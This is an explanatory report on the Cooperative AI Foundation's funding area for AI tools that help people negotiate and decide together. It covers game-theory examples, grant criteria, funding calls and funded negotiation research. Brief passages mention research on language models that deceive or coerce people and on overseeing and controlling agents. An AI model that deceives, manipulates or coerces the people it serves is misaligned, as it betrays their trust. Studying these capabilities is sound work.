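# The Cooperative AI Foundation's funding area on AI that helps humans cooperate

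## What the Foundation is and why it wants AI to help people cooperate

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a charity that funds research on cooperation involving artificial intelligence. Most of its research areas concern AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf, and what happens when many of them interact. In one area, "AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation" (the human cooperation area), CAIF instead looks for AI tools that help groups of people with conflicting interests negotiate, decide together and resolve conflicts.

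Six researchers announced the charity in the journal *Nature* on 4 May 2021. Their commentary, excerpted by the University of Waterloo, called for research on "social tools and infrastructure that promote cooperation", among other things. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, committed $15 million. It took the name Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the *Polaris Ventures* entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. The funder is now called Macroscopic Ventures, and the forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry lists reducing existential risks from conflict among its current aims, with cooperative AI as one route.

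The Cooperative AI Foundation says its mission is to support research that raises the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI, for everyone's benefit. By this it means the skills that promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, though it acknowledges that researchers have yet to define those skills fully. In a job listing, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), the Foundation adds that it wants to "expand the potential of AI to improve human cooperation" and warns that research priorities may have to change as AI advances. Brigit Goebelbecker became chief executive in October 2026 (Fernández Ashman, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, 2026).

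The ideas behind CAIF are slightly older than the charity. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed cooperation as a research programme for AI, and five of the paper's eight authors are CAIF trustees or advisers. Allan Dafoe is a trustee, as is Thore Graepel, who joined the board in October 2025 (Norman and Hammond, 2025, *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*). Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson are advisers. CAIF's rationale and the paper come largely from the same group, so agreement between them adds little support.

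### Two towns and a river

Dafoe and colleagues define a cooperation problem as a situation in which the parties could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. In the difficult cases, the parties have mixed motives, meaning their interests partly agree and partly conflict. In an invented example, two towns draw water from the same river, and each can either limit its use or take as much as it likes. The table shows what each town gets, with Town A listed first.

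| | Town B limits | Town B overuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Town A limits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Town A overuses** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Town B limits its use, Town A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by overusing. If Town B overuses, Town A gets 0 by limiting and 1 by overusing. Either way, Town A gets 1 more by overusing. Town B faces the same choice, so both overuse, and each ends up with 1 when it could have had 3.

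The towns already understand their situation. Suppose they buy an AI tool that studies their water records, works out that joint restraint is worth 3 to each town, and drafts a treaty requiring it. The treaty is good, but the payoffs in the table are unchanged, so each town still gains 1 by breaking it after signing.

If we subtract 1 from every payoff and halve the result, the table becomes the Prisoner's Dilemma that Dafoe and colleagues use as their hardest two-party case. They write that in this game "no amount of improved understanding or communication would help". They sort the means of cooperation into four capabilities (understanding, communication, commitment and institutions), and the river example is a convenient way to see how much each one can help.

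Understanding, in their sense, means taking proper account of what actions will lead to and of what other parties want, believe and will do. It matters a good deal in practice, because real towns have no payoff table and might need a tool that forecasts the river's flow to learn that overuse harms them at all. But in the game as given, a town that understands everything perfectly still has the same reason to overuse the river.

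Communication helps more when a town isn't tempted to overuse while its neighbour holds back. If overuse brought 1 whatever the other town did, the example would become what game theorists call a Stag Hunt. A town that expected its neighbour to hold back would want to hold back too, since 3 beats 1, and only the fear of being left with 0 would stop it. Announcing that it will hold back would be enough, provided the neighbour believed it. A tool that finds the good agreement and gets everyone to see it would be very useful here. If overusing while the neighbour holds back brings 4, as in the original example, the announcement loses its value, because a town that planned to overuse would make it too.

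The towns in the original river example need a way to commit. If Town A can bind itself to limit its use if and only if Town B does, Town B must choose between a payoff of 3 if both limit their use and 1 if both overuse, so it limits. An unconditional promise from Town A would fail because Town B could overuse the river and get 4. For the conditional commitment to work, Town A must be able to observe Town B's pumps, and Town B must believe that Town A can't back out. Dafoe and colleagues note that such one-sided conditional commitments are hard to construct, and suspect that most conditional commitments in society need the consent of several parties, as contracts do.

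Institutions are the surrounding rules and norms, and the bodies that enforce them. If a river authority fines overuse more than 1, restraint becomes the better choice in both columns of the table. If it catches only half the breaches, the fine has to exceed 2. Repetition can also make restraint the better choice, even without an authority. If the towns face this choice every year and one breach ends cooperation for good, a town that cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later year. That is attractive only to a town that values next year at less than a third of this one. Dafoe and colleagues pass on a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions, or "changing the game", is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem, which would mean that the AI tool that drafts the treaty helps with the easier kind.

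### Where tools for people fit in the 2020 paper

Human cooperation is a modest part of the paper. Dafoe and colleagues see three ways for AI research to contribute. It can produce tools, such as translation software, reputation systems and algorithms for group decisions; agents able to cooperate, such as self-driving cars and personal assistants; and research insights, for instance into social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The human cooperation funding area is mainly about tools, but anyone designing an institution with AI will also need the insights.

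The paper also distinguishes two perspectives. From the individual perspective, the aim is to help one party reach its goals among others. From the planner perspective, the aim is to raise the welfare of the whole group, usually through policies, institutions or central mechanisms. An AI adviser to Town A's negotiators fits the first, and an AI system that proposes a water-sharing scheme for the valley fits the second. CAIF wants better collective outcomes, so its human cooperation area falls mostly under the planner perspective. Dafoe and colleagues add that neither perspective is sufficient alone, because a planner who misreads the towns' separate interests will propose something they reject.

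This work also differs from AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system do what its user intends. In the paper's terms, alignment is a "vertical" coordination problem, in which one party, the human, has priority over the other. Cooperative AI concerns "horizontal" problems among several parties whose preferences all count. Even if each town had an AI system that obeyed it perfectly, the two systems could still pump the river dry.

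Dafoe and colleagues remark that work on tools for human cooperation is usually aimed at a particular product need. They include it anyway, on what they call a bet that toolmakers would do better if they knew more about the science of cooperation, and that researchers would learn from the tools. They don't test this bet, but they offer some evidence that AI researchers had neglected problems of cooperation. Using keywords as a rough guide to subject matter, they found that around 10 to 15% of the citations to multi-agent research in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on purely conflicting interests, such as chess or two-player poker, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. These figures describe the field in 2020 and measure attention to games in general, with no separate count for tools that people use.

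### CAIF's own case, and how much of it is evidence

The Cooperative AI Foundation's page on this area, *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*, argues that AI could do a great deal of good because it may have a "potentially greater ability to identify mutually beneficial agreements" and to create new institutional designs. The Foundation's 2024 strategy describes war and climate change as "rooted in cooperation failure". It says that attempts to coordinate often fail because of too much information, too many conflicting values and too much uncertainty about consequences, and that AI "might eventually" help to improve institutions and overcome such problems.

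To support the diagnosis of war and climate change, Dafoe and colleagues cite international relations scholarship which holds that cooperation between rational parties fails only where they lack information or cannot make credible promises. This theory assumes that there is a deal both sides would prefer to fighting. They note that the players have some common interest in the overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games possible between two players with two options each. A count of possible games is a weak guide to how often real enemies have something to agree on, and Dafoe and colleagues say only that they "believe" purely opposed interests are relatively rare in the world.

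CAIF words its claim about AI's abilities as a forecast. It advises applicants that comparison with human baseline performance will often be helpful, which leaves projects to demonstrate that AI can do better than human negotiators or planners. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025) describes AI's "great potential" for human coordination problems and cites early examples in democratic institutions, including online deliberation in Taiwan. These examples show that AI is being used, but not whether people would have done as well without it.

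CAIF has described one mechanism in enough detail to examine, an AI go-between for negotiators. Negotiators who must save face at home may refuse to propose a compromise, because the offer itself would damage them if it leaked or came to nothing. *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024), CAIF's account of discussions at a retreat in California, proposes that each side tell an AI system in confidence what it could accept. If the two positions leave room for a deal, the negotiation can succeed; if they don't, the system securely erases what it was told. This is a plausible answer to a real communication problem, but two difficulties remain. First, each side can still exaggerate to the go-between to get a better bargain, and erasing the secrets doesn't prevent that. Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for solutions in mechanism design, the study of rules that make honesty pay, but also point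 to proofs that such rules cannot exist in general. Second, even when the go-between finds a deal, each side still needs a reason to trust the other to keep it, as the two towns did after signing theirs.

People who build such tools seem to share the worry. In July 2026 CAIF co-hosted a workshop in Seoul for AI researchers, democracy practitioners and developers of deliberation tools. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) reports that participants thought AI cannot change the incentives around contentious political questions and becomes less useful where people want opposing things. They considered Team Mirai, a Japanese party that uses an AI chatbot to turn citizens' complaints into draft policy. The party takes no position on divisive issues and holds a direct vote. When 57 participants voted on 33 statements at the end of the day, they agreed most with the prediction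 that most of today's AI tools for cooperation will break down when they run into real political incentives. This is opinion rather than evidence from a trial, but it comes from people sympathetic to such tools.

### The same skills can do harm

Dafoe and colleagues devote a section of their paper to the harm these tools could do if they work, and all of it applies to the river example. One harm is exclusion. If an AI system helps the two upstream towns share the whole flow between them, both are better off, but a third town downstream has no water. Firms that collude to fix prices also benefit at the expense of others. The tools can also enable coercion. If Town A learns how much water Town B keeps in its reservoirs, it can plan a fair division, but it also knows how long Town B would hold out if someone closed the sluices. A device that makes promises credible also makes threats credible.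 Designers can't simply leave out the means of coercion, because cooperation often depends on punishments such as the river authority's fine.

The authors hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to make people better off on balance. They argue that cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect that will often be smaller. They also argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, much as two chess players who both train keep the same relative strength. Their third argument is historical: larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to modern states, have tended to prevail over smaller and more parasitic ones. Much depends on the gains being widely shared, because gains in coercive skill won't cancel out if only Town A can afford the software. The historical argument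 is the weakest of the three, since the success of a large structure doesn't show how its members or neighbours fared.

CAIF replies that it wants differential progress, meaning faster advances in skills that raise general welfare across many settings than in skills that also serve deception, manipulation or coercion. Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin made the case for this at a seminar in March 2022, with the first condition being that someone can define and measure the difference between the two kinds of skill. CAIF's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022) describes what they presented on defining and measuring it as "early-stage work". The extent to which differential development is possible is still an open question, and CAIF invites proposals on it in another of its research areas, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*. A member of CAIF's staff, writing personally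 in *Cooperative AI*, accepts that understanding, communication and commitment are "potentially dangerous capabilities", but argues that others are developing them anyway, so the useful job is to study them and steer their development.

All of this concerns the skills of AI systems, as does recent work on misuse, such as the seminar the Cooperative AI Foundation scheduled for November 2026 on how AI agents persuade, deceive and coerce one another. Tools that people use raise the problem in a different form, because the same program can be harmless or dangerous depending on who has it. Software that estimates the other side's breaking point can help a mediator if both towns have agreed to use it, but a town that has bought it in secret can use it against the other. Ranking skills from safe to dangerous will not distinguish these cases, because the software has the same skill in both.

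Some of the paper's suggestions do transfer. Dafoe and colleagues propose that trusted mediators, hardware that verifies observations, and commitments that take effect only when several parties consent may favour cooperation over coercion. A funder can ask for these features in a tool's design and terms of use. A go-between that runs only if both towns opt in, and reports equally to both, is much harder to turn into a threat than a private adviser to one of them.

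But even if everyone in the negotiation consents, the third town still has no water. CAIF asks applicants in the human cooperation area to state the assumptions behind what they count as a beneficial outcome. In the river example, that would mean stating whether they count the effects on people downstream.

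## What the funding area accepts and where it ranks in the Foundation's agenda

In the human cooperation area, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for tools that help people with conflicting interests make collective decisions, including decisions about policy; tools that improve the collective outcome of negotiation, bargaining and conflict resolution; and tools for designing institutions or public services that make cooperation possible. In the river valley, examples could include a system that helps residents choose between a dam and water rationing, one that mediates between the two towns' negotiators, or one that works out what fine the river authority should charge.

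Designing institutions is probably the least familiar of these as a job for AI. *AI for Human Cooperation*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's introductory course, uses the example of *The AI Economist*, a paper in which one program learns to set taxes for a simulated economy while the programs that pay them learn to respond. Students then have to say what could go wrong if a neural network did this kind of planning.

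CAIF is willing to pay for early exploration as well as working tools, but either kind of project has to meet the same conditions.

### What a proposal has to show

The AI system must "directly address the mixed-motive dynamics of the problem". CAIF says it receives many out-of-scope applications in this area, and it rules out most uses of machine learning, including text summaries, image analysis, general data analysis and most chatbots. A program that only forecasts the river's flow would probably not qualify, even if the towns found it useful.

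The cooperation also has to be among groups of people. CAIF doesn't expect to fund work here on cooperation between one person and an AI system, and it has a separate area for incentives among self-interested AI agents. Its call for proposals, *Research Grants 2025* (2025), uses the slogan "AI for cooperation", not "cooperation for AI", which refers to helping people cooperate to build AI. A study of how rival AI companies could agree on safety standards would therefore be out of scope, though an AI mediator for their talks might not be. CAIF also gives low marks to projects in which everyone already wants the same thing, because it believes the most important failures of cooperation happen between parties with different objectives.

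The stakes must be high. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives four examples of domains that qualify:

- climate change
- armed conflict
- large-scale democratic systems and policymaking
- the design of institutions for a society in which AI agents are widespread

CAIF doesn't expect to fund work on social media, self-driving cars, or the efficiency of markets and companies, unless the applicant uses one of these as a test case for conclusions that should hold in more important domains. It also receives many out-of-scope applications on healthcare and agriculture, although it accepts that these domains may contain high-stakes cooperation problems. Applicants who choose a particular domain should involve its experts, and the people who would use the tool, in writing the proposal.

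CAIF gives priority to work it thinks is unlikely to happen without its money. This follows from its general policy of choosing activities by importance, tractability (how easy it is to make progress) and neglectedness (whether someone else would do the work anyway). It acknowledges in the 2025 call that neglectedness is often hard to judge. In practice, it checks whether an idea has commercial value, reasoning that a profitable idea can find other funding.

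This rule probably favours mediators over private advisers, because a company can more easily sell software that gets one town a better deal than software that serves both towns equally. If so, the rule also helps with differential progress, since private advisers are easier to misuse than mediators. A drawback is that a tool with no paying customers may have nobody to maintain it once its CAIF grant ends, after two years at most.

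Finally, applicants must define what they count as a beneficial outcome, and CAIF suggests comparing outcomes with what people achieve unaided. The definition can change which outcome counts as best. Suppose a program can propose two deals for the river. One gives the two upstream towns negotiating the deal a payoff of 3 each and the downstream town 0, and the other gives all three towns 2. If we count only the negotiating towns, the first deal is better, by 6 to 4. If we count everyone, the deals tie at 6, and if we care most about the worst-off town, the second deal is better. Comparing the program with a human mediator would be unfair if they were pursuing different goals among these.

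### Three invented proposals

The table applies CAIF's published rules to three invented applications to show how the tests work together. The first is for software that summarises the minutes of a city's climate committee. The second is for an AI mediator that helps two countries share a drying river. The third comes from a company whose program negotiates supply contracts for its customers.

| Test | Minutes summariser | Water mediator | Contract negotiator |
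|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on mixed motives | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Helps groups of people cooperate | Only indirectly | Passes | Doubtful |
| High stakes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Unlikely without CAIF's money | Fails | Probably passes | Fails |
| Benefit defined and compared with a human baseline | Possible | Possible but hard | Possible |

The summariser does not qualify, even though climate policy is one of CAIF's own examples. Good minutes won't reduce committee members' disagreement about who should pay for flood defences. Plenty of commercial software can also write minutes already. The applicant could address the disagreement by having the program condense what members said into proposals that opposing members would both sign, and then testing whether they do.

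The water mediator, which would work like CAIF's confidential go-between, is much closer to what CAIF wants. The stakes are high because it involves both drought and conflict between countries. The same software for two small towns might not qualify, and if the talks were mainly about irrigation, the applicant would have to explain why the mediator wasn't just another agriculture project.

The mediator's weak point is that its effect is hard to measure. Real water talks are rare and slow, and nobody can run the same talks twice, once with a human mediator and once with the program. The applicant could recruit volunteers for simulated talks and assign human mediators to half the groups and the program to the rest. This would compare the mediators fairly, but volunteers don't have to defend the deal to voters at home, so a good result might not carry over to real talks.

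The contract negotiator deals with mixed motives, because a buyer and a supplier both want a deal but disagree about the price. If it works only for the buyer, however, it is meant to improve the buyer's outcome, while CAIF wants better outcomes for the parties collectively. Its commercial value and its focus on the efficiency of companies also count against it. It would be the easiest of the three to evaluate, since companies sign contracts all the time. A university team could therefore study contract talks as a test case, provided it could argue that the findings would also apply to, say, peace negotiations.

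### How the 2025 call worked

These rules are narrower than the ones CAIF started with. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024), it deliberately made its 2024 call as broad as it could, and a large majority of the proposals were not about cooperative AI as it understands the term. It funded three for about £660,000 in total, less than half of what it had budgeted, and asked for revisions to two more. CAIF blamed itself for not explaining what it wanted, so for 2025 it listed specific research areas and required applicants to choose at least one.

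CAIF also split the review into two stages. Applicants first sent a proposal of up to two pages with an estimated budget, due on 18 January 2025. CAIF then invited a small number of them to write a full proposal, which they could revise in response to reviewers' comments before the final decision, expected by May. Every proposal CAIF funded in 2024 had required conditions or revisions, and it hoped that building revision into the process would let it fund more projects without lowering its standards.

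The change left everyone else somewhat worse off, because CAIF planned to spend about 40% less effort on the early stages and accepted that it would sometimes reject a good proposal by mistake. It also moved the final recommendations from outside advisers to its own staff, who could learn from one round to the next and answer for their choices. Advisers could still comment and make independent recommendations.

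The Cooperative AI Foundation set a minimum grant of £10,000 and no maximum. Its previous grants had ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median of about £150,000. A new early-career track offered up to £100,000 for projects of up to 12 months, carried out mainly by one person. Reviewers in this track also considered how far the grant would advance a promising researcher's career.

CAIF also wants research that will stay relevant to more advanced AI, and it is less likely to fund work that depends heavily on features of current systems that it expects to change. For example, a mediation tool designed around the weaknesses of current language models could be obsolete before a two-year grant ends.

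### One research area among several

Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, a notice to the university's researchers, lists all eight areas in the 2025 call. CAIF marked two of them as high priority, one on evaluating AI systems' cooperation-relevant capabilities (what they can do) and the other on evaluating their propensities (what they tend to do). Human cooperation was among the six areas not marked as high priority.

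CAIF had decided to give far less feedback to rejected applicants and, when it had time to give any, to favour strong proposals in high-priority areas. Many applicants in the field misjudge the scope, and the ranking made it harder for those in the human cooperation area to learn from a rejection. Human cooperation is still one of the six areas CAIF now lists. Collusion and multi-agent security are no longer on the list.

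CAIF's next big funding call did not cover human cooperation. In June 2026, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) announced up to $10 million for research on the risks of large numbers of interacting AI agents. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation, and ARIA is the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Google's charitable arm also supported the call. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million, well above the largest grant CAIF had reported by its 2025 call.

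The call has four areas:

- realistic environments for testing groups of AI agents
- the science of how networks of agents behave
- the infrastructure that agents use to identify themselves, build reputations and make commitments
- methods for overseeing and controlling agents once people have deployed them

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the full text of the call, explicitly excludes "AI for human cooperation". It gives AI-facilitated negotiation and mediation as examples, along with AI for democratic institutions, so the invented water mediator would have been ineligible. (The grant search site Granted AI gets this wrong. Granted AI's *Cooperative AI Foundation 2026 Research Grants for Multi-Agent AI Safety* includes human cooperation among the call's priorities, apparently carried over from CAIF's older list.)

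One of CAIF's four high-stakes domains, designing institutions for a society full of AI agents, is close to the subject of the new call. A proposal in this domain could, for example, develop a way for agents to settle disputes when an agreement breaks down. It would be eligible if its main purpose was to make the agents safe, but not if it was to help people cooperate.

The exclusion doesn't clearly show how CAIF now regards human cooperation. Schmidt Sciences gives three possible reasons for leaving a topic out: funders are pursuing it through other channels, it concerns single AI systems, or it falls outside the call's technical focus on whole systems of agents. It doesn't say which reason applies to which topic. The first would be compatible with continued support for human cooperation elsewhere, and the third would mean only that the subject didn't suit this call. CAIF also shared the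 call with several partners, so the scope may not reflect only its own preferences.

A plausible reason for the emphasis on agents appears in the Foundation's 2026 advertisement for a chief executive, where it wrote that advanced agents were becoming part of society much sooner than it had expected. It added that even its "foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means" might have to change, and it asked the new chief executive to set out a vision for the next phase.

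Brigit Goebelbecker, the first person to hold the post, came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, where she worked on strategy. In the announcement by Fernández Ashman, Gillian Hadfield, who chairs CAIF's trustees, spoke of the need to build AI for cooperation "with and for humans", a phrase that could cover almost everything CAIF does. As of 5 December 2026, CAIF's home page carried no statement from Goebelbecker about research priorities and listed no awards from the $10 million call, although CAIF had expected to announce them in the autumn.

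### Signs of continued interest

In May 2025 CAIF appointed Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, as a trustee. Tang helped build Join, a website for public participation in government that led to better access to tax software and changes in the rules on cancer treatment. *Audrey Tang Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025) linked the appointment to "one of our main aims", building AI that improves people's collective ability to overcome problems of cooperation.

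Seven months later, CAIF gave the subject even more prominence. Its *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025), an account of an AI governance meeting, describes two "central strands" of cooperative AI: avoiding the risks that arise when advanced AI agents interact, and building AI tools that help people cooperate. Six months later, the $10 million call covered only the first strand.

CAIF's seminars are a fair guide to the balance between its work on human cooperation and its work on AI agents. Judging by their titles and speakers, three of the 15 seminars scheduled between June 2025 and November 2026 were clearly about human cooperation. Raphael Köster of Google DeepMind spoke about modelling human behaviour to design better rules, his colleague Manon Revel spoke about AI and deliberative democracy, and Michiel Bakker of MIT spoke about automated oversight in a democracy. Most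 of the others concerned AI agents. CAIF also co-hosted the Seoul workshop on AI for democracy in July 2026, a month after it announced the call.

These activities show that CAIF is still interested, but they cost far less than research grants and don't commit it to making any. CAIF hasn't said it has dropped the area, and its page on human cooperation still describes the proposals it would like to see, but the 2025 call has closed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* (2026) is open until 20 December 2026, but it supports current and prospective PhD students, so a team could not use it to fund the water mediator.

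## Funded research on negotiation and group choice

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has published summaries of 17 research grants, and only one is clearly for a tool that helps people with conflicting interests reach agreement. CAIF's December 2024 list describes 12 grants, and a July 2025 page describes five more. The later page also mentions four other 2025 grants whose summaries had not yet appeared, so the total is at least 21. CAIF's blog index dates the grant list April 2026, and the total may have grown again by then.

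CAIF doesn't label these 17 grants by research area, so sorting them means judging from their summaries. Most concern AI agents. The clear exception is "AI for Humanitarian Crisis Negotiation and Beyond", which Finale Doshi-Velez leads at Harvard with $213,707 for 2024 to 2027. "Policy Aggregation", which Ariel Procaccia leads, also at Harvard ($233,264, 2024 to 2025), is borderline because it is about how an AI system should act for a group that disagrees. The two grants make up about 14% of the $3.1 million that CAIF awarded in dollars, which excludes six grants made in other currencies.

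A few other projects come close. A $450,000 project at the University of Washington and Berkeley measures how language models negotiate and deceive in conversations with people, but its purpose is to assess the models. Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University is developing ways to measure the capabilities that let AI systems coerce. Her work could help CAIF with differential progress, but it won't give negotiators a tool.

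CAIF's impact report is not much help in judging results. It covers work up to the end of 2024, and because many of the funded projects hadn't finished, it mostly describes activities and the reasons for expecting them to help (Tilli, 2025, *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*).

### Planning talks in a conflict zone

Humanitarian negotiators try to get aid to people in conflict zones. For example, an aid agency that wants to bring food to a camp might need a permit from the governor, safe passage from a militia and trucks from a donor.

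A standard coalition-building game gives each possible group of players a value. The problem is to find the way of dividing the players into groups that produces the most total value, and to decide how the members should share it. Four players can be divided into groups in 15 ways, and ten players in 115,975. In the camp example, the best grouping is obvious because the food arrives only if all four cooperate. But the agency still needs to know whom to approach first and what to offer. If it promises the governor that government guards will escort the convoy, the militia may refuse to let the convoy pass.

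In its summary, CAIF criticises the standard game for neglecting this step-by-step process and for not prioritising humanitarian goals across several rounds of talks. The people in the camp aren't players in the game, so a coalition could appear very successful even if it sold their food.

Doshi-Velez plans to adapt the game with two kinds of AI. The first, multi-agent reinforcement learning, is meant to find good strategies for building coalitions. In this method, several programs play a game repeatedly, and each shifts towards the choices that earned it higher rewards. The second, language models, will extract key information from unstructured case files. The project will then test the combined method with lay users in invented scenarios and with teams of frontline negotiators.

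CAIF's July 2025 summary lists no publications from the grant. Three Harvard papers are relevant to the plan and involve some of the same people, but that doesn't establish that CAIF funded any of them.

### A game of binding promises

The closest match is *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which Doshi-Velez co-wrote. It replaces the single final deal with a long series of small ones. Each player has a list of actions it can promise and can never withdraw a promise. The promises contribute to goals, which each player may like, dislike or not care about. Some goals take effect in proportion to the promises made, and others only once every required promise is in place.

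On each turn, one player picks a partner and proposes up to two new promises from each of them. The partner accepts if it expects to end up no worse off. Nobody receives a payoff until the last turn, so the players must judge deals while most of the agreement is still missing. Benac and colleagues compare three simple ways of doing this:

- The immediate rule counts only what the promises made so far are worth.
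- The optimistic rule assumes that a player will eventually get everything it wants, so it judges a deal only by the harm it adds.
- The pessimistic rule assumes that others will bring about some harmful outcomes anyway, so it tolerates more harm in return for progress.

One of their examples, the "poison pill", shows why the choice of rule matters. Two players would each gain 30 from a joint goal. The proposer bundles it with a second goal that gives the proposer 10 and costs the partner 25. Under the immediate rule, the partner accepts because it gains 5. Under the optimistic rule, it expects the 30 anyway, so it refuses the bundle. If the players later agree on the joint goal alone, they gain 60 in total, compared with 45 from the bundle.

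The table shows results for randomly generated games with ten players whose interests often conflict. Each figure is the average change in the players' combined payoff compared with each player acting alone, without negotiation.

| Kind of game | Immediate | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits and harms balanced | +14 | −14 | −34 |
| Mostly harmful goals | +6 | +12 | −186 |
| Mostly harmful goals, with poison pills | −13 | +12 | −197 |
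| Mostly beneficial goals | +47 | −261 | +54 |

No rule is best everywhere, so a negotiator would need to know what kind of situation they were in before relying on any of them. Many of the figures are negative, meaning the group would have done better without negotiating, though the −261 is very uncertain (its standard error is 240). Misjudged promises are one reason. Another is probably that two players can make a deal that suits them both but harms the other eight, as the upstream towns did to the town downstream. In games where the players' interests were better aligned, the choice of rule generally mattered less, and the best rule gained only 2 to 9 points.

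The most awkward finding for the grant's plan is that two reinforcement learning methods scored −45 and −46 in balanced games with conflicting interests, while the immediate rule scored +8. Benac and colleagues take this as a sign that generic learning methods struggle when the only reward comes at the end. The standard errors were about 26, so it isn't certain that the learned strategies were worse than no negotiation. The training was also very short. One of the two methods learned from only 250 playthroughs of ten small games, so a longer run could do much better.

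### Getting from case files to a plan

The same team tested the language-model part of the idea on position papers from a climate negotiation exercise. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read each party's paper, listed what the party wanted and what it could do, and scored its support for every goal. This produced games with 22 players, 45 goals and about 200 rounds. The pessimistic rule did best at +27, followed by the immediate rule at +19 and the optimistic rule at −83.

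When the researchers ran the extraction five times on the same papers, the lists of actions had an average similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.79 for the lists of goals. Differences in wording may explain some of that gap, but the model was less consistent about what the parties want, which is what a negotiator most needs to be sure of. Benac and colleagues call the results "real-life negotiation games", although people playing the parts of countries wrote the papers and programs then played the games.

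In an earlier study of real cases, *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (2024), Ma, Su and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in planning templates for two anonymised negotiations. One template, the Island of Agreement, sorts facts and norms into those the parties share and those they dispute. For one case, GPT-4's 30 versions of this template had an average similarity of 0.93 to a version by practitioners. GPT-4 took seconds, while negotiators took a week or more. But the score compares the general meaning of whole texts, so it might barely change if GPT-4 made a mistake that could get a driver killed, such as listing a militia's consent as an agreed fact when the militia still disputed it.

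Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*, interviewed 14 negotiators about what they want from an AI tool. In a trial, 18 others used ChatGPT for about 20 minutes to plan a negotiation, then used a purpose-built interface for about the same time to plan a second one. For each issue, the interface showed a range of possible compromises, marked the ones that crossed either side's limits, and could list the risks of each.

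The negotiators preferred seeing options and risks to receiving recommendations. One said of ChatGPT's advice on what to prioritise and what to avoid, "that's up to me to decide". All of them used ChatGPT first, which may have affected the comparison. The researchers also collected opinions but didn't score the plans. The study is good evidence about what experienced negotiators will accept, but it can't show whether the interface would get more aid through.

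This preference matters for Doshi-Velez's project because a program that searches for the best sequence of deals naturally produces a recommendation. The team could instead have it show several sequences with the risks of each. That would suit the negotiators better but make the tool's contribution harder to measure.

### Combining preferences that have no common scale

The benchmark adds up the players' payoffs, which makes sense only if a point is worth the same to everyone. Procaccia's Policy Aggregation project tries to avoid that assumption. Its aim is to find a policy, meaning a rule for what an AI system does in each situation, that is good for a whole group of people who want different things.

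The system learns what each person wants through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences from behaviour. Behaviour can show that someone prefers one outcome to another, but not the scale of their utilities (numerical measures of how much they value each outcome). Multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten would not change their choices.

CAIF's summary describes two ways to avoid this: voting, which uses only each person's ranking of the alternatives, and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together and chooses the option with the largest product. Suppose policy A gives three people utilities of 10, 10 and 1, while policy B gives them 6 each. The table compares both methods to simply adding up utilities, first with these numbers and then with the third person's utilities multiplied by ten.

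| Method | Original numbers (A, B) | Choice | Third person's scale × 10 (A, B) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2 votes, 1 vote | A | 2 votes, 1 vote | A |
| Sum | 21, 18 | A | 30, 72 | B |
| Product | 100, 216 | B | 1,000, 2,160 | B |

Changing the third person's units changes which policy has the higher total, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The policy with the higher product stays the same, because both products grow tenfold. Majority voting is also unaffected, but it picks a policy that leaves the third person with very little.

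Multiplying what each party gets, rather than adding it, favours options that leave nobody far behind. In the river valley, the deal that gave the three towns 3, 3 and 0 had the same sum as the one that gave them 2 each, but its product was 0 rather than 8.

However, Nash welfare depends on where each person's scale starts. If we add 10 to both of the third person's original utilities, policy A scores 1,100 and policy B scores 576, so the choice switches to A. Adding a constant doesn't change what anyone would choose either, so behaviour can't reveal the right starting point. In a negotiation, the natural starting point is what each side gets if the talks fail, but if a system learns only from watching people, someone has to give it a starting point.

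Voting on policies is also impractical when there are too many to rank. With just 20 situations and three possible actions in each, there are about 3.5 billion possible policies. The project therefore planned to check whether the methods are computationally feasible, as well as asking people to assess the behaviour they produce.

Policy Aggregation is a borderline case because the people whose preferences it combines don't have to talk to each other or agree to anything. It could help a planner who already has authority over the river, but a town that knew its water use was being tracked could overuse water to look needier than it was. CAIF also started the grant before it wrote its current scope tests for human cooperation, so the award doesn't show that CAIF would classify the project as human cooperation today.

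### Doctoral students in the area

CAIF also supports this work through its PhD fellowship, which took 16 people in 2025 and 14 in 2026. Judging by their short biographies, about seven of the 30 work at least partly on how people negotiate, deliberate or combine their preferences.

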